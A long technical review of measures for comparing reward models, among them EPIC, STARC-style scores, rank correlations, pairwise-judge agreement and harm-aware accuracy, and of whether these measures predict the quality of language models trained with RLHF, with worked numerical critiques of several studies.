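The published use of EPIC closest to language reward models is in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a simulated humanoid robot with rewards from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The reward for a state is the similarity between a picture of the robot and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers labelled a sample of pictures 1 if they showed the goal and 0 otherwise, and the team computed the EPIC distance between CLIP's scores and the labels.

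Both rewards depend only on the state the robot reaches. EPIC's canonicalisation then subtracts only a constant, so the distance is simply the Pearson distance between scores and labels. Let $p$ be the share of pictures that show the goal, $m_1$ and $m_0$ the average CLIP scores of goal pictures and other pictures, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all the scores. The correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

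This distance measures how well CLIP separates pictures of the goal from other pictures. CLIP compares every picture for a task with the same sentence, so subtracting the overall mean also centres the scores by prompt and gives a true EPIC distance. With several sentences, subtracting the overall mean would leave the offsets between them in place.

A two-valued label also limits how small the distance can be. If CLIP's scores are normally distributed and the goal pictures are exactly the top-scoring half, CLIP separates them perfectly, but the correlation is only 0.80 and the distance is 0.32. If the goal pictures are instead the top tenth, the distance is 0.46. Distances to a goal label are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same pictures.

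Rocamonde and colleagues compared four sizes of CLIP on the kneeling task. The distance fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. The robot's success rate, meaning the share of trajectories in which it knelt at least half the time, was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. They point out that it would have been hard to predict from the distances at what model size the success rate would jump.

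The choice of pictures may have helped the largest model. They came from policies at different stages of training on that model's reward, so they may not include poses that the smaller models overrate and that policies trained on those models would find. A correction that removes irrelevant parts of CLIP's representation also lowered the distance for kneeling at every model size, but it didn't fix the three tasks that the robot had failed to learn properly.

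*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC distance in a similar way for vision-language reward models. It reports that fine-tuning brought them closer to the true reward by this measure in every environment tested. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) instead uses the distance as one of several criteria for choosing which comparison to ask a person about next.

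### A STARC score for toxicity rewards

The STARC scores for text come from research that tries to recover the reward a language model was trained on from its outputs. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write less toxic text, with a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then collected 20,000 pairs of responses, one from before this training and one from after, and fitted new reward models to score the later response higher. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the reward model gets wrong or scores nearly equally, which they call failures.

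To measure how close a recovered reward is to the classifier's, they subtract each reward's mean, divide by the sum of the absolute values, and add up the absolute differences. The result lies between 0 and 2, and would be twice the Pearson distance if the two sets of scores were jointly normal. The last column below uses this relationship. AUC is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one.

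| Method | AUC | "STARC" score | Implied Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.894 | 0.686 | 0.34 |
| Max-entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 | 0.35 |
| Max-margin, failures found from labels | 0.904 | 0.669 | 0.33 |
| Max-entropy, failures found from labels | 0.909 | 0.628 | 0.31 |
| Max-margin, failures found from small margins | 0.898 | 0.850 | 0.43 |
| Max-entropy, failures found from small margins | 0.922 | 0.822 | 0.41 |

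Patel and colleagues write that the variant that finds failures without labels has the lowest STARC score. This contradicts their table, where the two variants that use small margins have the highest scores. The last row has the best AUC of the six but the second-worst distance. This can happen because AUC depends only on how often examples from one group outscore those from the other, while the distance also depends on how far apart the scores are.

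The paper's appendix also gives a different formula from the main text: the average squared error that remains after shifting and rescaling the true reward to fit the recovered one as closely as possible. For positively correlated rewards, this equals $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)(1-\rho^2)$, where $\hat r$ is the recovered reward and $\rho$ is its correlation with the true reward. Doubling all the recovered scores quadruples the error. A reward model that gives every response the same score gets a perfect zero. A recovered reward that is the exact opposite of the true one does no worse than an unrelated one, because the formula doesn't allow a negative scale factor. The last column of the table is meaningful only if its numbers come from the formula in the main text.

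Even that formula isn't a STARC metric when there is more than one prompt, because Patel and colleagues subtract one overall mean instead of a separate mean for each prompt. This matters less here because their rewards depend only on the response, so they can't include an arbitrary offset for each prompt. But some prompts lead to more toxic responses than others, and two rewards that both reflect this difference will look more alike than they are within any one prompt.

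Patel and colleagues also found that the distance fell as they raised the share of training pairs that contrast a toxic response with a harmless one. They take this as a sign that such pairs help recover the reward. But they measured the distance on the training data, so part of the fall may come from the changed mix of text. For example, suppose a recovered reward equals the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two is 0.45 if the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the sample, and 0.89 if that standard deviation is 2, with no change in the reward model.

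The earlier paper *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), in the same line of work, used Kendall's $\tau$ instead. In a demonstration with 500 short sentences, half ending in a toxic adjective and half in a harmless one, the recovered reward had a $\tau$ of 0.40 with the true one. The true reward took essentially two values, and with the usual correction for ties, even a graded score that separates two equal groups perfectly has a $\tau$ of only 0.71, so 0.40 is less weak than it looks. The comparison also ranks sentences across different prompts, so it isn't an EPIC-like distance either.

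### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided having to choose responses by limiting them to a single token and scoring every possible one. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

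With only one prompt, offsets between prompts can't affect the result, so one can read the correlations as a rank version of EPIC with all tokens equally likely. All ten models correlated positively with one another but differed considerably. Two models from the same developer put "LOVE" and "freedom" first. The lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words about violence for one, and mostly fragments of computer code for the other.

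To explain the pattern, Christian and colleagues regressed the correlations on several kinds of similarity between the models. Closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard and sharing a base model together accounted for 80% of the variation, and leaderboard closeness had by far the larger coefficient. This result rests on only 45 pairs of models, and the pairs are not independent because each of the ten models appears in nine of them.

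They then moved to more natural answers, using about 7,500 people, things and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. The average $\tau$ between two reward models was 0.55, which means that two models ranked about 78% of item pairs in the same order. For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.76 and a distance of 0.35, close to the figures for the summarisation models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained from different pretraining seeds. The average $\tau$ between a reward model and the website's visitors was 0.29, which corresponds to about 65% of pairs in the same order and, again for normal scores, a distance of 0.53.

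The visitors aren't a representative sample and they see images, so some of that gap is expected. But the models also share errors that comparing them with one another would not expose. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful text may have taught the models to avoid terms for identity groups altogether.

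Rank correlations also hide large differences in scale. The variance of the token scores was below 0.001 for one model and 12 for another, so their standard deviations differed by a factor of more than 100. This difference matters to anyone who uses raw scores with a fixed KL coefficient.

The comparison covers every possible answer only when answers are limited to one token. When the team searched for longer answers to the same question, one model gave 9.4 to a three-token string, two asterisks followed by "LIFE.", although its best single token scored 4.6. Weighting the tokens by their probability under the reference policy would keep unlikely answers from dominating the comparison.

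### Open reward models and a rubric

Comparisons on full responses raise the problem of offsets again. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from a rubric. A language model grades each response separately on 89 criteria, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. They made three versions, with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B as the grader, and compared each with five open neural reward models.

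The main comparison used requests that test the balance between helpfulness and harm. Each of the 200 prompts had about four candidate responses: two from a public dataset, a softened version of the more harmful one, and a refusal. With Gemma and Qwen, the rubric reward agreed with the neural models about as well as the neural models agreed with one another. With GPT-OSS, the Spearman correlation was only 0.35 to 0.45. When the rubric's weights were constrained so that they couldn't reward undesirable behaviour, the correlations were 0.69 to 0.91 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.37 to 0.50 for GPT-OSS. Agreement was lower on the other tests, which covered flattery, discrimination and politics.

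Half of the candidates came from the same dataset in all three versions, so the low figures for GPT-OSS are probably due more to how it grades than to the responses it was given.

Gaebler and colleagues ranked all 799 responses together and don't mention centring the scores by prompt. Each response's rank depends on comparisons with 798 others, only three of which answer the same prompt. The correlation therefore mostly reflects comparisons between responses to different prompts, which have no effect on training, so it can't substitute for an EPIC-like distance. It may be too high if the models give low average scores to the same hard requests, or too low if their offsets for each prompt are arbitrary. The scores already exist, so recomputing the correlation after subtracting each prompt's average would resolve this with almost no extra work.

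Gaebler and colleagues caution that close agreement between reward models isn't always good, because models trained on human preferences can share a bias towards flattery. One way to look for shared biases is to compare each model's scores with a third quantity. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this for five open reward models, correlating their scores for 4,800 responses with how typical each response is of a particular language model's style. If two reward models both score that style highly, both correlations will be high even though the distance between the models is small.

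*reward-lens* (2026) compares the internal workings of two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. For one pair of responses, it tracks how the preference for the better one builds up from layer to layer. The two models' curves had correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. This similarity differs from the kind EPIC measures, because two models' preferences could form at the same depth even if the models ranked most other pairs differently.

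### Responses that people rate about equally

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses Spearman's correlation to compare reward models' scores with average human ratings of alternative responses to open-ended queries, many of which have no single best answer. It reports the correlation for the full set of responses, for those that people rate about equally, and for those on which people disagree. According to the paper, reward models give different scores to responses of comparable quality, which leads training to favour one of them for no good reason.

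A lower correlation on the near-equal responses would be weak evidence for this complaint, because selecting responses with similar human ratings lowers the correlation for any reward model. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 on the full set and both sets of ratings are normally distributed. Keeping only responses whose human ratings have a quarter of the original standard deviation reduces the correlation to 0.18. The same effect probably helps explain why Christian and colleagues found a $\tau$ of only 0.19 between models and visitors on the 100 items that visitors ranked highest. It doesn't explain why $\tau$ was even lower, at 0.08, on the 100 items that visitors ranked lowest.

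The size of the score gaps would be better evidence. If people are evenly split between two responses but a reward model scores one 2 points higher, the KL-optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of that response over the other by $e^{20}$. A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, and *Artificial Hivemind* standardises the reward models' scores, which removes the original units.

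Part of the test uses ratings of pairs of responses to the same prompt. If a reward model's rating of a pair is the difference between its two scores, any offset that depends only on the prompt cancels, and the correlation on the full set resembles EPIC applied to whole responses. On the selected subsets, the correlation covers only pairs of closely matched responses.

### Preference models without scores

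Some preference models take a prompt with two responses and return the probability that the first is better, or just which one is better, without scoring either response on its own. Language models used as judges often work this way. Training on such comparisons can work well. *MatrixReward* (2026) tests several methods that build rewards by comparing a policy's responses with one another. One of them, RRC-SCR, averaged 61.8 on four writing and chat benchmarks, against 56.1 for DAPO, a relative of GRPO that here used a separate score for each response.

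Let $\ell(y_1,y_2)$ be the log odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. A reward model that explains these odds through the Bradley-Terry formula exists only if

$$\ell(y_1,y_2) + \ell(y_2,y_3) = \ell(y_1,y_3)$$

for every three responses to a prompt. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 70%. The first two log odds add up to 1.69, but $\ell(A,C)$ is −0.85. The best-fitting scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair, so they lose everything the preference model says about the three responses.

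The simplest way to compare two language reward models is to measure how often they prefer the same response in a pair. This ignores confidence. If one model gives the first response a 51% chance of winning and the other gives it 49%, they count as disagreeing, although their probabilities differ by only 2 points. Models that give it 55% and 95% count as agreeing, despite a 40-point difference. When probabilities are available, the average difference between them is usually more informative.

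The centred correlation is also a correlation of score differences, which are log odds under the Bradley-Terry model. It therefore extends to pairwise models, even those that don't produce scores. One can correlate the log odds of two such models and convert the result to a Pearson distance. The log odds are infinite when a model assigns a preference a probability of 0 or 1, so one has to cap them.

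When only verdicts are compared, coded as 1 and −1 with every pair entered in both orders, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1, and the Pearson distance is the square root of the disagreement rate. At 80% agreement, the distance is 0.45. For two reward models with normally distributed scores and the same agreement rate, the distance between their scores is only 0.32, so distances based on verdicts and distances based on scores shouldn't be ranked together.

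Judges introduce two sources of error that reward models don't have. First, a judge may favour whichever response comes first. Two judges that always pick the first response, regardless of the text, agree 100% of the time if both see the pairs in the same order. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes this bias. Second, verdicts can change from run to run. Two runs of a judge that prefers A 70% of the time agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), so 58% agreement between two judges might mean that they are identical. Running each judge several times per pair allows their estimated probabilities to be compared instead.

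None of these measures is connected to trained policies in the way that the centred correlation is for reward models. When a preference model does not assign scores, there may be no best response, so a training method can instead search for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the cycle of A, B and C, that policy gives each response a third of the time. A second preference model with the cycle reversed has the opposite preference for every pair, but training on it leads to the same policy if there is no KL penalty.

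Other methods turn comparisons into a number for each response, such as its win rate against other responses from the same policy. Win rates average one half, so they are already centred and can be correlated like ordinary rewards. But they depend on how often the policy gives each response. If it gives A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, their win rates in the cycle are 54%, 40% and 56%, and training favours C. Once C makes up 80% of responses and A and B 10% each, the win rates are 36%, 64% and 50%, and training favours B. A distance between two judges' win rates therefore holds only for the policy that supplied the responses, and one has to measure it again as training changes that policy.

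## Whether the measures predict the trained language model

A regret bound covers the worst case, but a developer choosing among reward models wants to know what usually happens. In control tasks, EPIC predicted well when the differences were large, as in Gleave and colleagues' maze, where distances ranged from 0.04 to 0.78. But it ranked two similar robot-arm rewards in the wrong order. Serious candidates for a real project are usually all fairly good, so a measure has to rank them by small differences.

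### Rewards written as code

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) contains a larger test of this kind. It compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function as a computer program, a policy trains on it, and the language model revises the program based on the results. Each task has a reference reward that the language model never sees. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward for four of these systems. They used ten robot-arm tasks from the MT10 suite and four tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten repeats and five rounds of revision.

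The rewards were much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On MT10 the average distance was about 0.2 for three systems and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On MuJoCo the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74. But distance didn't predict which rewards trained better policies. The Spearman correlation between distance and a reward's rank by benchmark score was −0.08 on MT10 and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached ±0.4 on single tasks. Revision didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference on MT10. Over the five rounds, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of system and task and rose significantly in 10.

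Three features of the experiment make a correlation near zero likely even if EPIC works as intended. The distances cover a narrow range. On six of the ten MT10 tasks the systems scored close to the maximum, so the ranks there depend largely on noise. The benchmark score also differs from the return under the reference reward. On MT10 the score is the share of episodes in which the simulator registers success at least once. The reference reward is a hand-designed sum of terms for reaching, grasping and placing, and a reward can be far from that sum and still lead to success.

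The researchers chose a modest training setup because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. The scores therefore partly measure how easy a reward is to learn from, but EPIC ignores potential shaping, a common way to make learning easier.

They also computed the distances only on transitions from a competent policy, which rarely visits the states where a bad reward would lead a policy astray. Such transitions hid the flaw in Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward.

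The evidence is indirect for language models. A robot policy trained from scratch has to discover useful behaviour over hundreds of steps, so reward shaping matters a great deal. A language model already writes sensible answers when training starts, it gets one score per response, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy. The robot result is a reason not to assume that a small EPIC distance identifies the best of several good rewards, but it doesn't show that a centred correlation would fail to identify the best one for language models.

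### Human votes after training

The most direct test for language models uses people's opinions of the trained policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine reward models and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. They collected 12,190 votes over six days, including votes on three untrained models for comparison.

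They then checked which of 12 metrics, measured beforehand on the reward models, predicted the votes. Seven metrics used 16,038 earlier votes from the same website, divided into seven prompt categories. The other five used questions with checkable answers from five benchmarks, with 32 responses to each question. The table shows one of these five, the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred a correct response to an incorrect one, averaged over the five benchmarks. The Arena score is a rating calculated from the votes, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

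| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| No further training | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
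| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The choice of reward model made a modest difference. The best and worst policies were 44 points apart, which means voters would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error.

Ranking accuracy on the earlier human votes was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the trained policies' ratings, which rose to 0.80 when they gave the most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any single domain during training. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

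Nine reward models are too few to establish this firmly. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. There were also 74 chances to find a high correlation, from seven metrics in seven categories and five metrics on five benchmarks. In the table, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score is 0.60, but it falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations had almost no relationship with the votes. Frick and colleagues calculated them by using each reward model to rank 20 well-known language models and comparing that ranking with the one from human votes. This does not directly test a distance based on centred correlation, which measures agreement on individual responses to the same prompt. A reward model can rank the language models correctly while misjudging many individual responses.

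The training method also favoured ranking accuracy. For each of 8,000 prompts, a reward model scored 16 responses from the starting model. The top-scoring response became the preferred one in a training pair, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. DPO then trained the policy on these pairs. Only the order of the scores affected training, so the reward's scale, its variance and the gaps between scores had no effect. Frick and colleagues caution that methods such as PPO, which train on the policy's own new responses, may need different qualities in a reward model.

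### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to RewardBench and tests whether scores on it predict the policy's results. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains, including factuality, maths and safety. In five of them, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Most prompts are unpublished questions from real users. This matters because a benchmark that borrows its prompts from the tests later used on the policy can correlate with those tests just because the questions are the same.

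The sixth domain, Ties, measures more than ranking. Its prompts have several equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3, "green" 2 and the wrong answer "brown" 1.5. It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown, and training on it would push the policy towards always answering "red". Shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change this comparison of gaps, just as it doesn't change the centred correlation.

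Malik and colleagues report that benchmark scores correlate strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, but they describe the scores as only a helpful signal for PPO. They found that the best reward model for PPO depends on the training setup. Performance can drop significantly if the reward model and the policy come from different families of base models, so the reward model at the top of the leaderboard may be a poor choice. A distance measured on a fixed set of responses has the same limitation, because it assigns each reward model one number regardless of the policy.

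### How a mediocre response can stall training

Shang and colleagues offer a theory of why accurate reward models don't always train better policies. It covers a simple policy with one prompt and no KL penalty. Each response's logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage (its score minus the policy's average score), so the logit of a common response with a fairly good score can rise faster than that of a rare response with an excellent score.

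One of their simulations has five responses. The table gives the initial rates for the ground-truth reward and for an altered reward that scores the mediocre response as low as the bad ones.

| Response | Initial probability | Ground-truth reward | Rate of change in logit | Altered reward | Rate of change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
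| Bad (three of these) | 15% each | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the ground-truth reward, the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the best one's. Because probabilities add up to 1, the best response at first becomes less likely, even though it has the highest score. In the simulation, the policy concentrated on the mediocre response and stagnated. This delay was longer when the best response started with a probability of 5% than with 10% or 15%. Under the altered reward, the best response is the only one with a positive advantage, and the policy moved straight towards it.

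The theorem generalises this example. Let $p$ be the initial probability of the best response. Training with the ground-truth reward takes time at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ to get within a given distance of the highest possible reward. Training with the altered reward takes time at most proportional to $p^{-1}$, so the difference between the two times grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero. The proof shows that the best response keeps losing probability until the policy gives the mediocre one almost all the time. The gradient then nearly vanishes, because the average score is almost equal to the score of the only likely response.

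The proven advantage can be arbitrarily large, but it grows slowly. The ratio of the two bounds grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, so making the best response a million times rarer increases it by a factor of 2.9. The theorem also assumes that the responses have nothing in common, so raising one logit doesn't change the others. Shang and colleagues show that if the mediocre and best responses have similar features, progress towards one can help the other, and a decent score for the mediocre response may even be necessary. A passable essay and an excellent one on the same topic probably share many features. If the features point in opposite directions, the delay gets worse and training may never reach the best response.

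Reward variance doesn't explain the stall. The initial variance is 0.82 under the ground-truth reward and 0.19 under the altered one, so a developer who picked the reward with the higher variance would choose the slower one. The variance under the ground-truth reward falls sharply later, once the policy has settled on the mediocre response.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

A reward error here is any difference between the proxy reward used for training and the ground-truth reward. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on how fast the ground-truth reward rises:

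| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy learns to produce the bad response |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy can stall on it |
| A response gets a wrong score below the policy's initial average | Benign, unless it is one of the best responses |
| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Benign in a short enough run |
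| A common mediocre response gets a low score | Can be beneficial, because the policy doesn't stall on it |

A wrong score below the average is usually harmless because training makes the response less likely anyway, and the exact score affects only how much less likely. The same wrong score can harm one policy but not another, because the average score and the response probabilities both depend on the policy.

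The claim that partial credit can stall training was tested on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with prompts that set two conditions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each condition met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one condition was much easier than the other at the start, the model trained with partial credit sometimes learned only the easy one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both conditions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With other pairs of conditions, partial credit worked well and all-or-nothing failed. These results support the claim, but they don't give a developer a simple rule for when to avoid partial credit.

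### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers usually have preference labels but no ground-truth rewards, so they can't sort errors into the categories above. One category is still partly visible, because anyone can check whether a response scores below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues use this to modify ranking accuracy. Each example in a dataset $S$ has a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more rejected responses $y_k^-$, and $\bar V(x)$ is the reward model's average score over responses sampled from the policy. Harm-aware accuracy is

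$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r; S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,\{y_k^-\}) \in S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response 0.5 and the rejected one 1, while the policy's responses average 2. Ordinary accuracy counts this wrong order as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training on this reward would still discourage the rejected response, which scores below the policy's average.

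Shifting all the scores for a prompt, or multiplying them by a positive constant, doesn't change the measure, because $\bar V(x)$ changes with them. But the measure is so lenient that a reward model gets 100% if it scores every response in the dataset below the policy's average, even if it ranks them all in the wrong order. In the example, training would discourage the preferred response too, even if it was excellent.

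Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to examples whose responses the policy rarely writes. This was not consistently helpful.

### Thirteen reward models and four language models

To test the measure, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each, for 156 training runs in total. They used RLOO with four responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.01, and made two passes through about 9,800 prompts. They treated ArmoRM as the ground truth and used its preference labels to measure accuracy on 500 of the training prompts and, separately, on RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain.

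The table below gives Spearman correlations with the gain in ground-truth reward, calculated from their published results. The last two columns show how much of the largest available gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on the training prompts.

| Language model | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Gain lost by choosing on accuracy | Gain lost by choosing on harm-aware accuracy |
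|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3% | 3% |

Shang and colleagues report that all correlations on the training prompts stayed below 0.4, so the highest value in the table is 0.4 only because of rounding. They conclude that harm-aware accuracy is typically the better predictor, but that evaluating reward models reliably remains an open problem. Harm-aware accuracy's advantage comes from the two Llama models, since the two measures rank the reward models identically for Qwen. Qwen3-1.7B-Base hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so its own responses probably scored poorly and few responses in the dataset fell below their average score.

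Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts in every case. For OLMo, it ranked the reward models in almost the reverse order of the gains they produced, and the two with the lowest benchmark accuracy produced the two largest gains. Malik and colleagues found the benchmark score a helpful signal for PPO, though they warned against choosing a reward model by its score alone. This result is much more pessimistic, but it doesn't refute their finding because the setups differ in the algorithm, the labels and the measure of success.

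The same reward model can improve one policy and harm another, and no measure that ignores the policy could predict both results. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, which has an accuracy of 82.8% on the training prompts, produced the largest gain of the 13 reward models for OLMo. But training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it lowered the ground-truth reward by 1.9, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons.

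The measures may still be useful despite low correlations, because many of the gains were nearly the same. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, nine of the 13 reward models produced gains between 0.268 and 0.290, while repeated runs with the same reward model varied by up to 0.018, so the order of those nine is partly random. The correlations are also imprecise with only 13 reward models, since a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.7.

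The reward models' accuracies were also close together, between 77.8% and 86.4%. If scores were normally distributed, these accuracies would correspond to Pearson distances of only 0.21 to 0.34 from ArmoRM. Both this experiment and the one with reward code therefore tested whether a measure could separate fairly similar candidates, and neither covered the wide range of distances over which EPIC succeeded in the maze.

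### The argument against EPIC-type measures

These categories strengthen Shang and colleagues' objection that EPIC, DARD and STARC ignore policy gradient training. A reward error that changes the ordering of policies can be benign or even beneficial, while one that preserves the ordering can slow training.

In the five-response example, the ground-truth and altered rewards have a correlation of 0.25 on responses from the initial policy. Their Pearson distance is 0.61, not much less than the 0.71 for unrelated rewards. A developer who chose by distance would therefore reject the altered reward, even though it gets the policy to the best response sooner than the ground truth does.

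The reply that reward distances were never meant to measure training speed applies to this example, because the altered reward only makes training faster. A policy trained on the ground truth also reaches the best response if training runs long enough.

Best-of-n sampling, where only the ranking counts, is a fairer test of a distance. In the example, best-of-4 with the ground-truth reward scores an average of 0.76. With the altered reward it scores 0.14, because whenever the sample doesn't contain the best response, the mediocre and bad ones tie and one is chosen at random. The error that helps training greatly lowers the score here, which is consistent with the large distance.

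The evidence on best-of-n is also more encouraging. Malik and colleagues found a stronger link there than with PPO. For Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation models, the correlation between models on ordinary samples closely matches their shortfall under best-of-n. But Frick and colleagues found that, on programming problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. A few wrong programs with very high scores can cause this but hardly affect the correlation over all responses.

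The objection also applies less to the KL-regularised regret than to a correlation. Suppose the five-response example had a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$. The KL-optimal policy for the ground truth would give the best response 42% of the time and the mediocre one 58%, since the reference policy strongly favours the mediocre one. The KL-optimal policy for the altered reward would almost always give the best response. Measured by the ground-truth reward minus the KL penalty, this policy loses 0.09 of a possible gain of 0.79, or 11%. The regret is small because it depends on what the trained policy does, and this policy would rarely give the mediocre response. The correlation counts the error on that response at its full initial weight of 50%.

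The regret doesn't measure speed either, so it can't show that the altered reward would be faster. But it does show that the error is nearly harmless, which the Pearson distance doesn't.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have computed the centred correlation and the KL-regularised regret for a large set of language reward models and compared both measures with the results of training. Rocamonde and colleagues' EPIC distances for CLIP rewards come closest, but they cover only four models and a simulated robot.

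A good version of the experiment would start with a ground-truth reward and several initial policies from different model families. For each policy, one would sample responses to the training prompts, score them with every reward model, and calculate all the measures from those same scores. Otherwise, a measure could appear more predictive just because it was calculated from better data. The experiment should include at least 30 reward models, ranging from nearly random to excellent. With 30, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

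Each measure should then face the outcome it is suited to predict:

| Measure | Outcome it should predict best |
|---|---|
| Centred correlation with the ground truth | Ground-truth reward from best-of-n, and from long training runs compared at equal KL |
| KL-regularised regret | Ground-truth reward minus the KL penalty, after long training at a fixed $\beta$ |
| Reward variance combined with accuracy | Gain in ground-truth reward after a short run |
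| Ranking accuracy and harm-aware accuracy | Baselines for all of the above |

Measuring the policies at several points in each run would distinguish reward models that train a policy slowly from those that train it towards the wrong behaviour. If a reward model has a small regret but its policy performs poorly early on, the policy should catch up later. If it never does, either the regret estimate was wrong or the optimiser got stuck.

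Part of this would take little compute because the training runs already exist. To calculate harm-aware accuracy, Shang and colleagues sampled ten responses from each of the four initial policies for 500 prompts and scored them with all 13 reward models. If ArmoRM scored the same 20,000 responses, one could compute the centred correlations and compare them with the 156 finished runs. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models score 128,000 responses. Those scores would give the distance between any two of the models, and human votes are available on the policies trained with them.

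Estimating the regret would need new data, because at $\beta = 0.01$ an estimate from ten responses would depend only on the top-scoring one. A test would need a larger $\beta$, thousands of responses per prompt, or both. ArmoRM, which provides the ground truth, is itself a reward model and may share errors with the models under test. Human votes on a few of the trained policies would check for this.

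The comparison with ranking accuracy would be the most useful result for developers. Ranking accuracy needs only preference labels, while the centred correlation and the regret need numerical ground-truth scores or a trusted reward model to supply them. If accuracy on the policy's own responses predicted the trained models as well, developers would have little reason to collect those scores.
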